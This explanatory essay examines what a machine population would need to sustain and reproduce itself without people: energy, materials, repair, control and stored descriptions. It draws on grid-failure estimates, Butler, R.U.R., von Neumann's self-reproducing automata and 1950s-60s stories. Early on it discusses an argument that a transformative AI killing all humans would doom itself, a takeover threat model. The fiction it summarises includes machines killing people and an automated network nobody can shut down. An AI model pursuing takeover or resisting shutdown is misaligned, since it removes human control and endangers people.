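# What a Robot Civilisation Would Need to Sustain and Reproduce Itself, and the 1950s–60s Science Fiction Behind the Idea

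## What it takes for machines to keep going without people

A robot civilisation is a hypothetical population of machines that powers itself, repairs itself and builds its own successors without human labour. None exists, and every machine at work today depends on people, including the miners who dig its metals, the technicians who change its worn bearings and the engineers who know how to make its chips. The idea that machines might one day do without people is older than the computer. Victorian writers explored it within a few years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of it in the 1940s, and science fiction writers of the 1950s and 60s wrote about it repeatedly. Engineers have since tried to work out how much of itself a factory could make. The question has lately become more important in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI),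 because a system that got rid of humanity would also get rid of the workforce that keeps it running.

### The first night

Suppose that every person on Earth dies tonight and every machine stays exactly as it stands.

Without people, power stations would fail early, mostly from lack of attention while they still had fuel. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a column by SDStaff Una for the question-and-answer site The Straight Dope, estimates how long North American plants would run with nobody in the control room. Una is an engineer who has spent many months in such rooms. At a typical coal plant, bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold between eight hours' supply and a little over a day's. The plant would need an operator before the bunkers ran out, because a critical alarm comes up every one to three hours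 on average, perhaps for ash that needs flushing or steam that is too hot. Many coal plants would probably shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Nuclear plants can go 500 days between refuellings, but an unattended one might last only a few days to a week. Gas turbines need little watching, but the pipelines that feed them would hold their pressure for perhaps one to three days, or less if the pipeline controls lost electricity. Hydroelectric plants would last longest, at days or weeks.

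The grid that joins these plants also has to be controlled, because supply must match demand from moment to moment. When a winter storm hit Texas in February 2021, demand soared while power stations froze, and the only way left to balance supply and demand was to disconnect customers (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants dropped out within a few hours, even with people working to stop the collapse. People also separated a working section of the grid in western New York, with nearly 6,000 megawatts of supply, and later used it to restart the rest. SDStaff Una expected that with nobody doing this work, scattered blackouts would begin after four to six hours and most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24.

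These figures are one engineer's judgement from a time when coal generated about 51% of American electricity, a share that has since fallen steeply. A fresh estimate would change the number of hours but seems unlikely to turn a day into a year. The comparison with a slower disaster is more useful than any single number. SDStaff Una also considered this case, in which some operators survive and can prepare. Coal plants then run on the 45 to 60 days of fuel in their yards, or for six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear plants run for perhaps a year or longer, and dams run until an essential component wears out. Loss of control therefore ends the supply in about a day, while a lack of deliveries takes months to do so and a lack of spare parts may take years.

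Without people, a data centre would run only briefly after the grid failed. Its batteries would carry the load for the few minutes that diesel generators need to start, and the generators would run until their tanks were empty, because the lorries that refill them would have no drivers. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post about transformative AI (TAI) from the research group AI Impacts, argues that current AI systems are nowhere close to self-sufficient, since their electricity comes from an external grid, and that an AI that killed everyone at once would probably be killing itself. Even with unlimited electricity, the data centre would eventually stop, because fans, disks and power supplies fail every week in a large data centre and nobody would replace them.

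A robot factory's arms can weld and bolt all night, but the line stops at the first jammed part or empty bin that needs a person to clear or refill it. Even with power and robots that can clear jams, the factory can build more robots only until its stock of motors, bearings and chips runs out. Other factories make those parts from materials mined and refined elsewhere, and all of these sites would lose power at the same time as the robot factory.

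A machine population therefore needs six things. It needs a steady supply of energy. It needs materials (ore, oil, sand, water, scrap) and also parts, which are listed separately because turning iron ore into a ball bearing takes many steps. It needs repair labour, meaning something with hands and tools that can find and fix faults. It needs control, which is the watching, balancing and deciding that operators do in a control room. Finally, it needs a stored description of what to build, including drawings, recipes, process settings and program code.

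The description of how to build the machines becomes important once they wear out and need replacing. If each machine lasts *L* years on average, a steady population of *N* machines needs *N*/*L* new ones every year. If servers last five years, a fifth of them need replacing each year. In von Neumann's theory, the description is a separate component, which he supplied to a "universal constructor", a machine that builds whatever the description specifies.

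### Maintenance, replication, sufficiency, closure

Self-maintenance means keeping an existing stock of machines working by repairing them and replacing their parts. An automatic lighthouse can run for a while with very little of it. A sensor turns on the lamp at dusk, solar panels charge the battery, and in some lights a small mechanism swings a fresh bulb into place when the old one burns out. The bulb changer is the only part that does self-maintenance, and it can do so only until the spare bulbs run out. The rest of the lighthouse keeps working between visits from people because its builders made it sturdy.

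A machine or group of machines self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself. Some hobbyists' 3D printers do part of this by printing plastic brackets and gears for another printer of the same design, but a person has to buy the motors, electronics and heated nozzle and assemble the printer. Such a printer has partial closure. Closure is the share of everything a system needs for a copy of itself that the system can supply. It can be measured by mass, kinds of part, energy or information, and the choice makes a large difference. A machine that can make 95 of its 100 kinds of part has 95% closure by kinds. If the missing five are chips and tiny bearings, its closure by mass may be above 99%, but it still can't produce one working copy unless those parts are supplied from outside.

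Self-sufficiency is the ability of a machine population, with its mines, factories and power plants, to survive and grow with no human labour. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed a similar definition of self-sufficient AI. A large industrial country falls short of this standard, even though it repairs its machines, makes most of its new ones, including the machine tools that make machine tools, and adds factories every year. It imports some of what it needs, and it depends on human workers, without whom the power grid would go dark on the first night. Only the world economy comes near full closure, meaning that it needs little from outside itself except sunlight, but it too depends on human labour, drawn from a population of about eight billion.

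A machine can have one of these properties without another. For example, a machine that copies itself from parts supplied by people replicates but is not self-sufficient. Over a long enough time, though, self-maintenance requires almost everything that replication does, because spares run out and the machines then have to make and fit every one of their own parts, starting from raw materials.

Software is much easier to copy than hardware. An AI model is a large file, and sending it to a second computer requires no mine or smelter. One running copy can become a million if the hardware for a million is already installed and switched on. The number of working chips therefore limits the number of copies, and without new chips that limit falls as the old ones fail. Although fast copying doesn't supply more robot hands, it does ease some of the six requirements, since a repair skill that one robot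 has learned can pass to every robot with the same software and suitable hands.

Physical reproduction can be the work of a whole industry rather than a single machine. A humanoid robot that assembles another from a kit has performed only the last step of a very long process. The copper mine, smelter, motor works, chip plant, power station and assembly hall must together produce more robots, and also more mines, smelters and chip plants. The test is whether the industry can make every part of itself.

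### Butler's clover

Samuel Butler reached that last idea in 1872. He had left Cambridge to farm sheep in New Zealand, where he read Darwin, and on 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. He argued that people were creating their own successors and would in the course of ages become the inferior race. He said people would still feed the machines, set them right when they were sick, deliver their young, and bury their dead or work the corpses up into new machines. His list covers energy, repair, manufacture and recycled materials.

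Butler concluded from the list that machines would probably treat people kindly, as a sensible farmer treats his horses, because they would depend on people much as people depend on animals. He argued that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and that if mankind ceased, the machines would be "as badly off or even worse". They would remain dependent until they developed reproductive organs of their own. In his letter, Butler put that day far off, but he observed that machinery already helped to make machinery and that human self-interest also favoured machine reproduction. He ended the letter by demanding that every machine be destroyed.

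It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas in the nineteenth century, notes that commentators disagree on whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it, and by 1865 he was describing machines as extensions of the human body. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall imagined a machine that made slightly varied copies of itself, so that those best at getting fuel would stay active longest. The narrator of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) came close to a modern specification when he foresaw machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction".

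The fullest version is "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) that answer the objection that machines have no reproductive system. The argument is that any machine that can systematically produce another machine has one, and that nearly all machines were made with the help of other machines. People make the machines do this, but insects do as much for many plants. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, and nobody says that clover therefore has no reproductive system. By the same reasoning, people are part of the machines' reproductive system, as the bee is part of the clover's.

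Butler argued that a complicated machine is really "a city or society", so it is a mistake to look for a single parent. Each part of a steam engine, he wrote, has its own special breeders that make only that part. A critic could still object that machines do not breed their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble, but Butler pointed out that most ants and bees do not breed either. They gather food and leave breeding to a few.

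The point about special breeders has held up well. It describes how industry works and shows that a self-reproducing machine need not be a single robot. The comparison with clover is weaker, because a clover plant grows its own seed, with the plan for a new plant inside, and needs the bee only for pollination. The steam engine needed people to keep the drawings, dig the ore and run the lathes. And clover that relies entirely on one kind of bee dies out when the bee does, as the letter of 1863 had in effect conceded. Machines plainly "reproduce" if people are counted as part of the system, but counting them does not keep the power on after they are gone.

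### The lost formula in R.U.R.

Butler expected machines to treat people gently because the machines would depend on them. In *R.U.R.*, the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1920) that introduced the word "robot", the robots kill everyone anyway. The title of the 1923 English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, is the name of a company that makes artificial workers in an island factory. The company uses a secret formula to make them from a chemical substitute for living matter rather than metal, and the best of them last about twenty years.

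In their manifesto, the rebels order all robots to kill every human being but spare factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials, and then return to work. The company's managers, under siege, are not very worried. They plan to escape by ship with the inventor's manuscript, which one of them calls "our trump card", because the robots cannot make more robots without it and will soon have to come to terms. They do not know that Helena, the general manager's wife, has just burned it.

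A year later the robots have dug a billion tons of coal and have nine million spindles running day and night, and they have no room left for what they produce. They have energy, materials, labour and control, but they cannot make a robot. The machinery yields only shapeless lumps, with skin that will not stick to the flesh. Eight million robots have died in the year, and within twenty years none will remain. If robots last twenty years at most, they have to replace at least one in twenty every year to maintain their population.

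The robots spared one man, Alquist, because he worked with his hands. He is a builder who knows no physiology, and he cannot rediscover the formula even when the robots offer him their own living bodies to dissect. Čapek resolves the problem with two robots of an experimental type who have fallen in love. The factory remains useless, but Alquist sends the pair out as a new Adam and Eve, to reproduce as animals do.

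The single manuscript is implausible as engineering, because a company that sold robots all over the world would surely keep a second copy, and a modern design would be stored on many servers. The scene with Alquist is harder to dismiss. The robots tell him that they can do anything human beings show them, but by then nobody is left who could show them. A second copy of the manuscript would have helped only if it held everything the dead engineers knew, and experienced workers seldom write down everything they know.

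## Von Neumann's theory of machines that build copies of themselves

The robots in *R.U.R.* had coal, factories and willing workers, but no description of a robot. Von Neumann put a written description at the centre of the first rigorous theory of how a machine could copy itself. He outlined the theory in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. By "automaton" he meant any machine, real or on paper, that works by definite rules. He developed the theory further in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited these lectures and an unfinished manuscript into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death.

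### Why machines seem to make only simpler things

In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann remarked that two contradictory statements can each seem obvious. Factories suggest that a machine makes only things simpler than itself, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. This seems reasonable, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus the equipment to read the description and act on it. The parent would then have to be more complicated than its product, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Living things suggest the opposite, since organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods simple organisms have had much more elaborate descendants.

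Von Neumann used "complication" to mean the difficulty of what a machine can do, rather than how intricate the machine is. He said he had no way to measure complication.

Von Neumann's solution began with the universal computing machine that the English logician Alan Turing had described in the 1930s. Given a tape describing any other computing machine, it imitates that machine, even one twice its size, because the tape holds the extra complexity. But Turing's machines produce only marks on a tape, and von Neumann wanted a machine that built other machines from the same kinds of parts as its own.

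Von Neumann imagined a few kinds of elementary part, floating in large numbers in a reservoir, and asked whether someone could assemble them into a machine that would then build exact copies of itself. The answer depends on which parts are allowed. If one of them is already as capable as a living organism, there is no problem left to solve, and if they are single atoms, the problem becomes one of chemistry. He thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough, and admitted that only common sense could justify the choice.

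### The constructor, the copier and the controller

The machine has three components. The universal constructor, A, builds any machine X from floating parts when it receives a description of X, which von Neumann wrote as φ(X). The copier, B, duplicates any description. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order. A description is itself a chain of elementary parts, so the machine can build a description too.

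Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself, and attach its own description to it. In the Hixon version, reproduction takes three steps:

1. C switches on A, which follows φ(A + B + C) as a set of instructions and builds a second A + B + C. The new machine is complete but has no description.
2. C switches on B, which copies φ(A + B + C) piece by piece, without interpreting it.
3. C inserts the copy into the new machine and cuts it loose.

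One copy of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) has become two. In the Illinois version, the copying comes first and the constructor, A, uses up a description as it reads it. Burks pointed out that the copier, B, must therefore make three copies for parent and offspring to end up with one each.

The machine uses the description both as instructions and as something to duplicate, and reproduction fails if either use is missing. If A never follows the description as instructions, the reservoir fills with descriptions but there is no second machine. If B never copies the description, the offspring has a working constructor but no description to follow, and the line ends after one generation. A fuller description that also described itself would not solve this, because it would have to describe its own extra length, and so on without end. Copying avoids the regress because a copier need not interpret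 what it copies.

A machine could in principle do without a stored description by examining another machine, listing its parts and connections, and building from the list, but von Neumann thought this needlessly hard. The parts of a real object connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones have been listed, whereas a description stored as a chain has a beginning and an end. The examining machine would also have to produce a description before it could build, so it is easier to start with one.

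Von Neumann argued that his reasoning was not circular, even though C handles a description that includes C. He had defined A, B and C to work for any X before he chose a particular X, so someone can build the machine first and write its description afterwards.

This also removes the puzzle about complication. The parent is a machine plus a description as complex as that machine, so it does not make its equal out of nothing. The offspring is also a machine plus a description. None of the three components can reproduce alone, and C only starts the other two, ties things together and cuts them apart.

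The scheme has an extension that matters more for a machine population than plain copying does. Suppose the description also covers some further machine D:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

The parent now produces both a copy of itself and a D. D can be anything that can be built from the available parts, such as a digger or a generator, and adding it only makes the description longer.

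### Mutation and the complexity threshold

Von Neumann required that a self-reproducing machine also be able to pass on random changes, because growing crystals make more of themselves too, and nobody counts them as living. In his scheme, a random change to a working part of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. If the change is in the part of the description that covers A, B or C, the parent still produces offspring, but they are usually sterile. If it is in the part that covers D, the offspring reproduces normally, and it and its descendants make a slightly different by-product, D′. Most mutations are therefore lethal, but a few are heritable and harmless or even useful, much as in biology.

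In his Hixon lecture, von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. He noted that the comparison is imperfect because a natural gene probably contains only general cues, not a complete description of the organism.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complication can only build machines simpler than themselves. Once past that level, they can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum would be "in the millions" of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

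Von Neumann's construction gives good reason to think that a machine can build others as complex as itself. Any figure for the minimum number of parts this requires has much weaker support. Von Neumann said he had no good estimate, and that the number would depend on how one defined the parts. Still, the idea of a threshold suggests that if a factory could make only some of what it needed to copy itself, each generation would be poorer than the one before unless somebody supplied the rest.

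### Floating parts and a grid of cells

Von Neumann worked on two models of a self-copying machine. Burks called one the kinematic model because it deals with movement and contact but leaves out force and energy. He reconstructed its eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann lecture in June 1948. Four handle signals. The first passes a signal on if it receives either of two inputs, the second if it receives both, and the third if it receives one input without the other, while the fourth is a source of signals. The other four kinds are a rigid girder, a muscle that shrinks to zero length when stimulated, an organ that welds two parts together, and an organ that cuts them apart. To join two girders, muscles pull their ends together, the welding organ fuses them, and the muscles relax.

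The machine identifies floating parts by testing whatever touches its two feelers. For example, a girder passes no signal, and a muscle contracts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how the machine throws back wrong parts until it finds the one it needs. Its memory is a zigzag chain of girders, with a protruding girder for a 1 and none for a 0. Von Neumann never fully designed the machine, and nobody ever built it.

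Theorems about floating girders were hard to prove, so Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician and friend of von Neumann, suggested a grid instead. In the cellular model, every square of an infinite chequerboard holds the same simple automaton, which is always in one of 29 states. Its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank, and nearly all the cells start in it. Sixteen states carry signals in the four directions, and half of these can also turn blank cells into working ones or working cells back into blanks. Four more combine and branch signals, and the remaining eight occur only briefly, while a cell is changing from blank to working.

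Von Neumann showed how a pattern of such cells could extend an arm into a blank part of the grid and set the cells at its tip to whatever states its memory specified. He left the manuscript unfinished in 1953, and Burks completed the design. The design established that, in this grid, one pattern can construct any pattern of inactive cells, including an inactive copy of itself, which it then supplies with a description and switches on. The result concerns logic, since the arm moves no material and consumes no fuel, and the "raw material" is already in place on every square. Running the design was also far beyond the computers of the day. Taylor and Dorin's history of the subject, *From Idea to Reality*, cites an estimate of about 200,000 cells for one machine with its tape, and dates the first computer implementation, a simplified one, to 1995.

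### What the theory takes for granted

Von Neumann's theory thoroughly covers two of the six things a machine population needs, control and description, and sketches a third, the labour of assembly. The reservoir supplies nearly everything else.

Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that by assuming the elementary parts, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. That half is how real matter comes to form such parts, which for an industry includes mining, smelting, chemical processing and machining. He also put off the problem of fuel. He thought of adding a battery to the catalogue later, but a supply of free batteries would not explain where their energy comes from. Freitas and Merkle note that living cells also take in ready-made nutrients. But the floating parts include working muscles and logic switches, the hardest products for a factory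 to make, so they are much closer to the finished machine than sugar is to a cell.

The floating parts are also perfect. Every girder is the same length and every weld holds. Von Neumann's machine has no gauges and no way to correct errors. A real population of machines would need both, because a lathe with a worn bearing cuts parts slightly wrong, and a second lathe made of those parts may cut worse ones.

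Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine does not repair itself, and Taylor and Dorin point out that almost any damage from outside could disable it. Von Neumann knew this difficulty well from computers, which were designed to stop at the first error so that an engineer could find it. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he described how the engineer divides the machine into sections to see which contains the fault, a method that works only when there is a single fault. Organisms keep working despite their faults and correct them in their own time, without an engineer. Von Neumann studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable components in separate work, but he never combined that work with the self-reproducing machine.

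The theory also assumes that a complete description of the machine already exists. Von Neumann suggested that, at first, this description should list the consecutive steps of construction rather than show how the finished pieces fit together. This would be useful in manufacturing, because a drawing of a motor leaves out most of what a worker does to make one. But the constructor can follow only the listed steps and has no way to find out what is missing. The robots in R.U.R. were in roughly the same position when they turned to Alquist.

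### Blocks, trains and artificial plants

Few people outside von Neumann's audiences knew of these ideas until the mathematician John Kemeny (1955) explained them to Scientific American readers in *Man Viewed as a Machine*. Within four years, other researchers had built two small devices that reproduced in a limited sense, and a mathematician had proposed a very large one.

In 1957, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger described wooden blocks that could copy a linked pair. Their simplest set has two kinds of block, A and B, lying in a narrow channel where they cannot pass each other. When someone shakes the channel, the blocks collide but never link. If the channel starts with one pair already hooked together as A-B, loose blocks that bump into it turn to the angle needed to hook up as further A-B pairs. A pair hooked as B-A produces only B-A pairs. The shaking supplies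 the energy, and the linked blocks store some of it in their raised position. Penrose later built longer chains that copied themselves block by block, somewhat as DNA does.

In Scientific American (1959), Penrose wrote that people might class a self-building machine with perpetual motion engines. His blocks show that reproduction as such can be very simple. Two blocks are far fewer than the millions in von Neumann's threshold, but they don't contradict it, because an A-B pair can make only A-B pairs. It has no constructor that could build anything else, and it passes on only the order of its blocks. Much of the ingenuity needed for copying was also in the shapes Penrose had carved. He argued that more elaborate versions could mutate and evolve, but the simple pair always copied itself exactly.

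In 1958 Homer Jacobson, a chemistry professor at Brooklyn College, used a model railway to demonstrate self-reproduction. Two kinds of self-propelled car circulated on an oval track with sidings. The A cars carried the assembly instructions in a mechanism inspired by punched cards, and the B cars could sense passing cars and switch the points. Jacobson parked an A car and a B car together on a siding as the first "organism". When a loose A car came round, the pair diverted it onto the next siding, then did the same with a B car to form a second organism.

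The railway worked, but Jacobson had supplied the track, the power and two very elaborate kinds of part. Every loose A car already contained its instructions, so the organism never copied its description, a step that von Neumann's scheme depends on. Jacobson sketched a version that would copy the instructions and another that would recycle dead organisms, but built neither. Taylor and Dorin report that he conceded his models were simple assemblies of complex parts, whereas living beings are complex assemblies of simple ones.

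Edward Moore (1956), in *Artificial Living Plants*, proposed a machine that would find its own materials, which neither device did, and earn money. He thought nobody was likely to build von Neumann's machine, because it would be useful only as a demonstration. His own would sit on a seashore and run on sunlight, through a solar battery or a steam engine. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium, chlorine, carbon and several other elements from sea water, and silicon and "possibly" aluminium and iron from the beach. From these it would make wires, gears, screws, relays and tanks, and then a copy of itself. Owners would harvest the machines as farmers harvest cotton, for instance for the magnesium in their frames. Moore warned that gold was a poor choice of crop, because a multiplying population of machines would soon make it cheap, and he thought fresh water a much better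 one.

An ordinary automatic factory would be simpler, as he admitted, but its output stays constant while a population of these machines doubles. If the population doubled every year, one machine would become more than a billion in 30 years (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion). Moore therefore judged designs by their doubling time, after subtracting the machines that break down or perish in storms. Six months or a year would be excellent. A population that grew no faster than money at compound interest, which at 5% takes about 14 years to double, would be a bad investment. (Von Neumann had also written about growth, in a separate model of an expanding economy.)

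Moore used simple geometry to argue that the machines should be small, or at least very thin. The energy needed to make a machine of length *L* rises with its mass, roughly as *L*³, while the sunlight that falls on it rises only as *L*². The time needed to collect enough energy for a copy therefore rises in proportion to *L*, and a machine ten times as long takes ten times as long to reproduce. He noted that pond algae double in less than a week, while a sequoia may take centuries. The machines would also need wheels or a propeller to spread out, or the offspring would block one another's sunlight and die.

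In theory, Moore's machines come much closer than von Neumann's to sustaining themselves without people. They gather their own energy and materials and make their own parts. They might not even need repair if they built new machines faster than old ones failed. But Moore offered no design. He considered the logic solved and the chemistry the hardest part, perhaps beyond the technology of his day. For example, his list of materials includes a magnetic metal for the motors and relays, but iron is one of the elements he was unsure the beach could provide. The machine must also make its own vessels that can withstand molten metal or acid.

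He guessed that the project would take five or ten years and $50 million to $75 million if chemists could find a short list of materials and simple ways to make them. Otherwise it might take decades and hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought the project would be easier than sending people to other planets. He would have left out the ability to mutate, at least at first, in case the machines acquired "undesirable characteristics". He also wanted international controls, since unchecked machines would soon fill the oceans and the continents.

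In a lecture in Berlin in 1957, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse approached the problem as one of manufacturing. As Taylor and Dorin recount, he imagined a workshop with enough different machines to make every machine in it, and asked what was the simplest such workshop that could grow into a complete industrial plant. He called this seed a "technical germ-cell", and hoped that engineers would one day plant factories rather than build them. Zuse did not address in the lecture how the workshop would store its instructions or control its machines, the two problems that von Neumann had largely solved.

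## Stories of factories and weapons that reproduce, 1953–1968

While Moore and Zuse were planning machines that would multiply for human benefit, fiction writers were imagining machines that multiplied with nobody in charge. Four works from 1953 to 1968 are worth reading closely because each writer had to decide what the machines would consume and what would stop them from multiplying. None contains a workable design, but readers can compare those decisions with the six requirements of a machine population.

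### Buried factories

Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* appeared in the May 1953 issue of the American magazine *Space Science Fiction*. In the story, six years of war with the Soviet Union have turned most of North America and Europe to ash. The governments of the American bloc have moved to the Moon with what remains of their industry. The few troops they left behind rely on "claws", small metal spheres with treads and spinning blades that track the warmth of living bodies. Automatic factories that once produced atomic projectiles now make the claws far underground behind the Soviet lines. Technicians on the Moon worked on the early designs, but people now keep well away from the factories, and the claws repair themselves.

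Major Hendricks crosses the wasteland to negotiate with the Russians and learns that the factories have begun to design claws as well as build them. One model looks like a stunted boy with a teddy bear and another like a wounded soldier on a crutch, and soldiers let them into their bunkers out of pity. Metal plates from wrecked robots identify these as the Third and First Varieties, so everyone wonders what the Second looks like. Hendricks discovers that Tasso, the young woman who saved his life, is the Second Variety only after he has told her how to reach the Moon base in his rocket. As a row of identical Tassos walks towards him, he sees that each carries the kind of bomb that Tasso used against the other robots, and he realises that the factories have started to make weapons against one another.

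Dick explains almost nothing about where the claws get their energy and materials. Ash clouds dim the sun, and nobody delivers fuel to the factories. A former weapons plant might hold enough nuclear fuel for years, but that is a guess. Scrap metal ought to be plentiful on a battlefield, but Hendricks walks past a wrecked tank that the claws have not taken, and a destroyed robot, with its aluminium ribs, motors and wiring, still lies where it fell the next morning. The only thing anyone sees the claws haul away is a dead Russian, whom they cut into pieces, and Dick never explains why.

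The claws do not reproduce in the strict sense either, because factories make them and no factory in the story makes another factory. In von Neumann's scheme, a claw would be the extra product D, without the machinery that copies the parent. With a fixed number of factories, the claw population would level off at *F* × *r* × *L*, where *F* is the number of factories, *r* is the number of claws each factory makes a year, and *L* is a claw's working life in years. Ten factories each making 1,000 claws a year, with a working life of two years, would support at most 20,000 claws, whereas Moore's artificial plants would have kept doubling.

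The robots still depend on people for some things. To reach the Moon, Tasso needs a rocket that human engineers built, and only Hendricks can unlock it and give her directions.

### A network that nobody can switch off

In Dick's *Autofac* (Galaxy Science Fiction, November 1955), a factory does copy itself. Wikipedia's article on the story calls it one of the earliest treatments of self-replicating machines and Dick's second, after *Second Variety*, though on the strict definition it was his first.

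A world war is again over or nearly over. A network of automatic factories, built to withstand bombing, still mines raw materials, manufactures food and goods, and delivers them to the survivors by driverless truck. The survivors want to make things for themselves and fear that the network will use up the raw materials first. They cannot find a way to tell it to stop. When they smash a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. When they pretend to be disgusted by the milk, they receive a form on which to tick the defect. They write that the product is "thoroughly pizzled", and the meaningless word brings out a machine that can talk but cannot discuss shutting down the network.

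This is a believable failure of control, and repairs would not help because nothing has broken. The network balances production and delivery very well, and its builders let customers correct an order, but they provided no working way for survivors to end the orders altogether.

The survivors then look for something the network lacks and settle on tungsten. They pile it where collecting machines from more than one factory will find it, and the machines fight over it. Dick's choice of tungsten was shrewd because a factory uses little of it by weight but cannot build a second factory without it. Tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal, the lamps and vacuum tubes of the 1950s used it for their filaments, and machine shops needed tungsten carbide to cut steel.

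The fight grows into a war between factories, which ruins the Kansas City factory the survivors opposed but also ends their deliveries. When they enter the ruins, they discover the lowest levels are still running. A tube is shooting metal capsules into the air. One capsule has split open, and inside it machines smaller than ants are building a tiny factory. One of the men wonders whether some of the capsules will leave the Earth.

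These capsules are seeds of the kind Zuse called a "technical germ-cell" two years later. Sending them far away also makes sense when the parent has used up its local ore, because a distant site may still have some. Moore wanted his artificial plants to spread out for a similar reason.

The seed is much less plausible than the war. It has to contain a power source, tools that can find and refine ore, and the description of a whole factory, and it has to survive being fired from a tube. The first tools are the size of insects, so they must build larger tools, which build still larger ones, and every stage needs its own materials. The seeds also need tungsten to grow into factories like the one that made them, so scattering them helps only if some land near a supply.

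### The scarcest metal

Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* is about scarcity. It appeared in Russian in 1958 and in English in June 1968, in the magazine International Science Fiction. Dneprov (1919–1975) was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press (2018). In the story, a military engineer named Cookling and his assistant Bud, the narrator, land on an equatorial island less than two miles across. They have three weeks and ten crates, seven of which hold ingots of iron, copper and zinc. The men spend three days wheeling the ingots round the island and leaving them in heaps, some containing all the metals and others only one. They also bury some of the metal.

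The last crate contains a metal crab weighing no more than ten pounds. It has six claws, two pairs of tentacles, eyes in front and behind, and a small mirror on its back that turns to follow the sun. When Bud's shadow falls across it, it walks back into the light. A second crab appears overnight. Cookling wants to breed a weapon that will eat an enemy's metal, and he expects competition on the island to improve it.

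The island's metal limits how many crabs can be built. If each crab needs an amount *a* of some metal and the island holds a stock *S*, there is enough of that metal for *S*/*a* crabs. The metal with the lowest *S*/*a* sets the limit for the whole population. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crab takes 7 pounds of iron, 2 of copper and 1 of zinc, and that the island holds 7,000 pounds of iron, 3,000 of copper and 500 of zinc. That is enough iron for 1,000 crabs, copper for 1,500 and zinc for 500, so the population stops at 500 with half the iron unused. The nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig taught the same rule about crops, whose growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest.

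A population that doubled every day would pass 500 on the ninth day. With unlimited metal, one crab would have more than 130,000 descendants by the seventeenth day, about when the ship is due back. At that rate, the size of the metal stock matters little, because twice as many ingots would keep the population growing for only one more day.

Once the ingots run out, the crabs take one another apart for the metal, and the larger ones win. With a fixed stock of metal, bigger crabs must mean fewer crabs. Eventually a giant crab kills Cookling, who has metal in his false teeth.

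A lack of energy might have stopped the crabs sooner. A mirror ten centimetres across collects about eight watts in full sun, or very roughly 200 kilojoules over an equatorial day. Melting ten pounds of iron takes more than 5,000 kilojoules, so even a crab that wasted no energy would need about four weeks of sunshine to melt the metal for one offspring. Cutting and bending cold metal takes far less energy, and a crab that bred overnight would have to do nearly all its work that way. Moore's geometry also implies that a giant crab, even one that wins every fight, should breed more slowly than a small one, because it has more metal for each square centimetre of mirror.

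The American writer John Sladek moved the setting from an island to the United States. His first science fiction novel, *The Reproductive System*, came out in London in 1968 and in America a year later as *Mechasm*. In it, a family firm in Utah can no longer sell its walking dolls, so it takes government money to develop machines that reproduce. The firm ends up with small metal boxes that consume metal and electricity and make more boxes, and they soon get out of control.

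The boxes can get metal more easily than a machine that starts from rock, because people have already mined, smelted and purified the steel and copper in cars, refrigerators and cables. A modern town holds several tonnes of steel per inhabitant. The boxes can skip the mine and much of the smelter, but they still have to separate the alloys, and the supply is finite because they also eat the factories that would make more cars. Electricity is a more immediate limit. While the boxes run on mains power, they depend on the people in the control rooms, and they would lose their supply within about a day of driving those people out.

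Of the four works, only *Autofac* has machines that get their materials largely from the ground. Cookling buys his ingots, Sladek's boxes consume the products of human industry, and the source of the claw factories' metal is unexplained. This difference is probably why *Autofac* is the most convincing of the four about materials. Its factories have run long enough to exhaust the good deposits, and the resulting shortage starts the trouble in the story.

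### Lysenko's factories and Darwin's crabs

In *Second Variety*, a survivor named Klaus sees a lizard that is exactly the colour of the ash and remarks that it proves Lysenko right. Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who then dominated Soviet biology, taught that living things change in response to their surroundings and pass the changes on. His theory was bad biology, but it fairly describes the claw factories, which change their designs in response to the soldiers' defences. Soldiers shoot metal spheres on sight, so the factories build a robot that looks like a child. American troops wear wrist tabs whose radiation disables the claws, so the new models, which include Klaus himself, have a lead lining.

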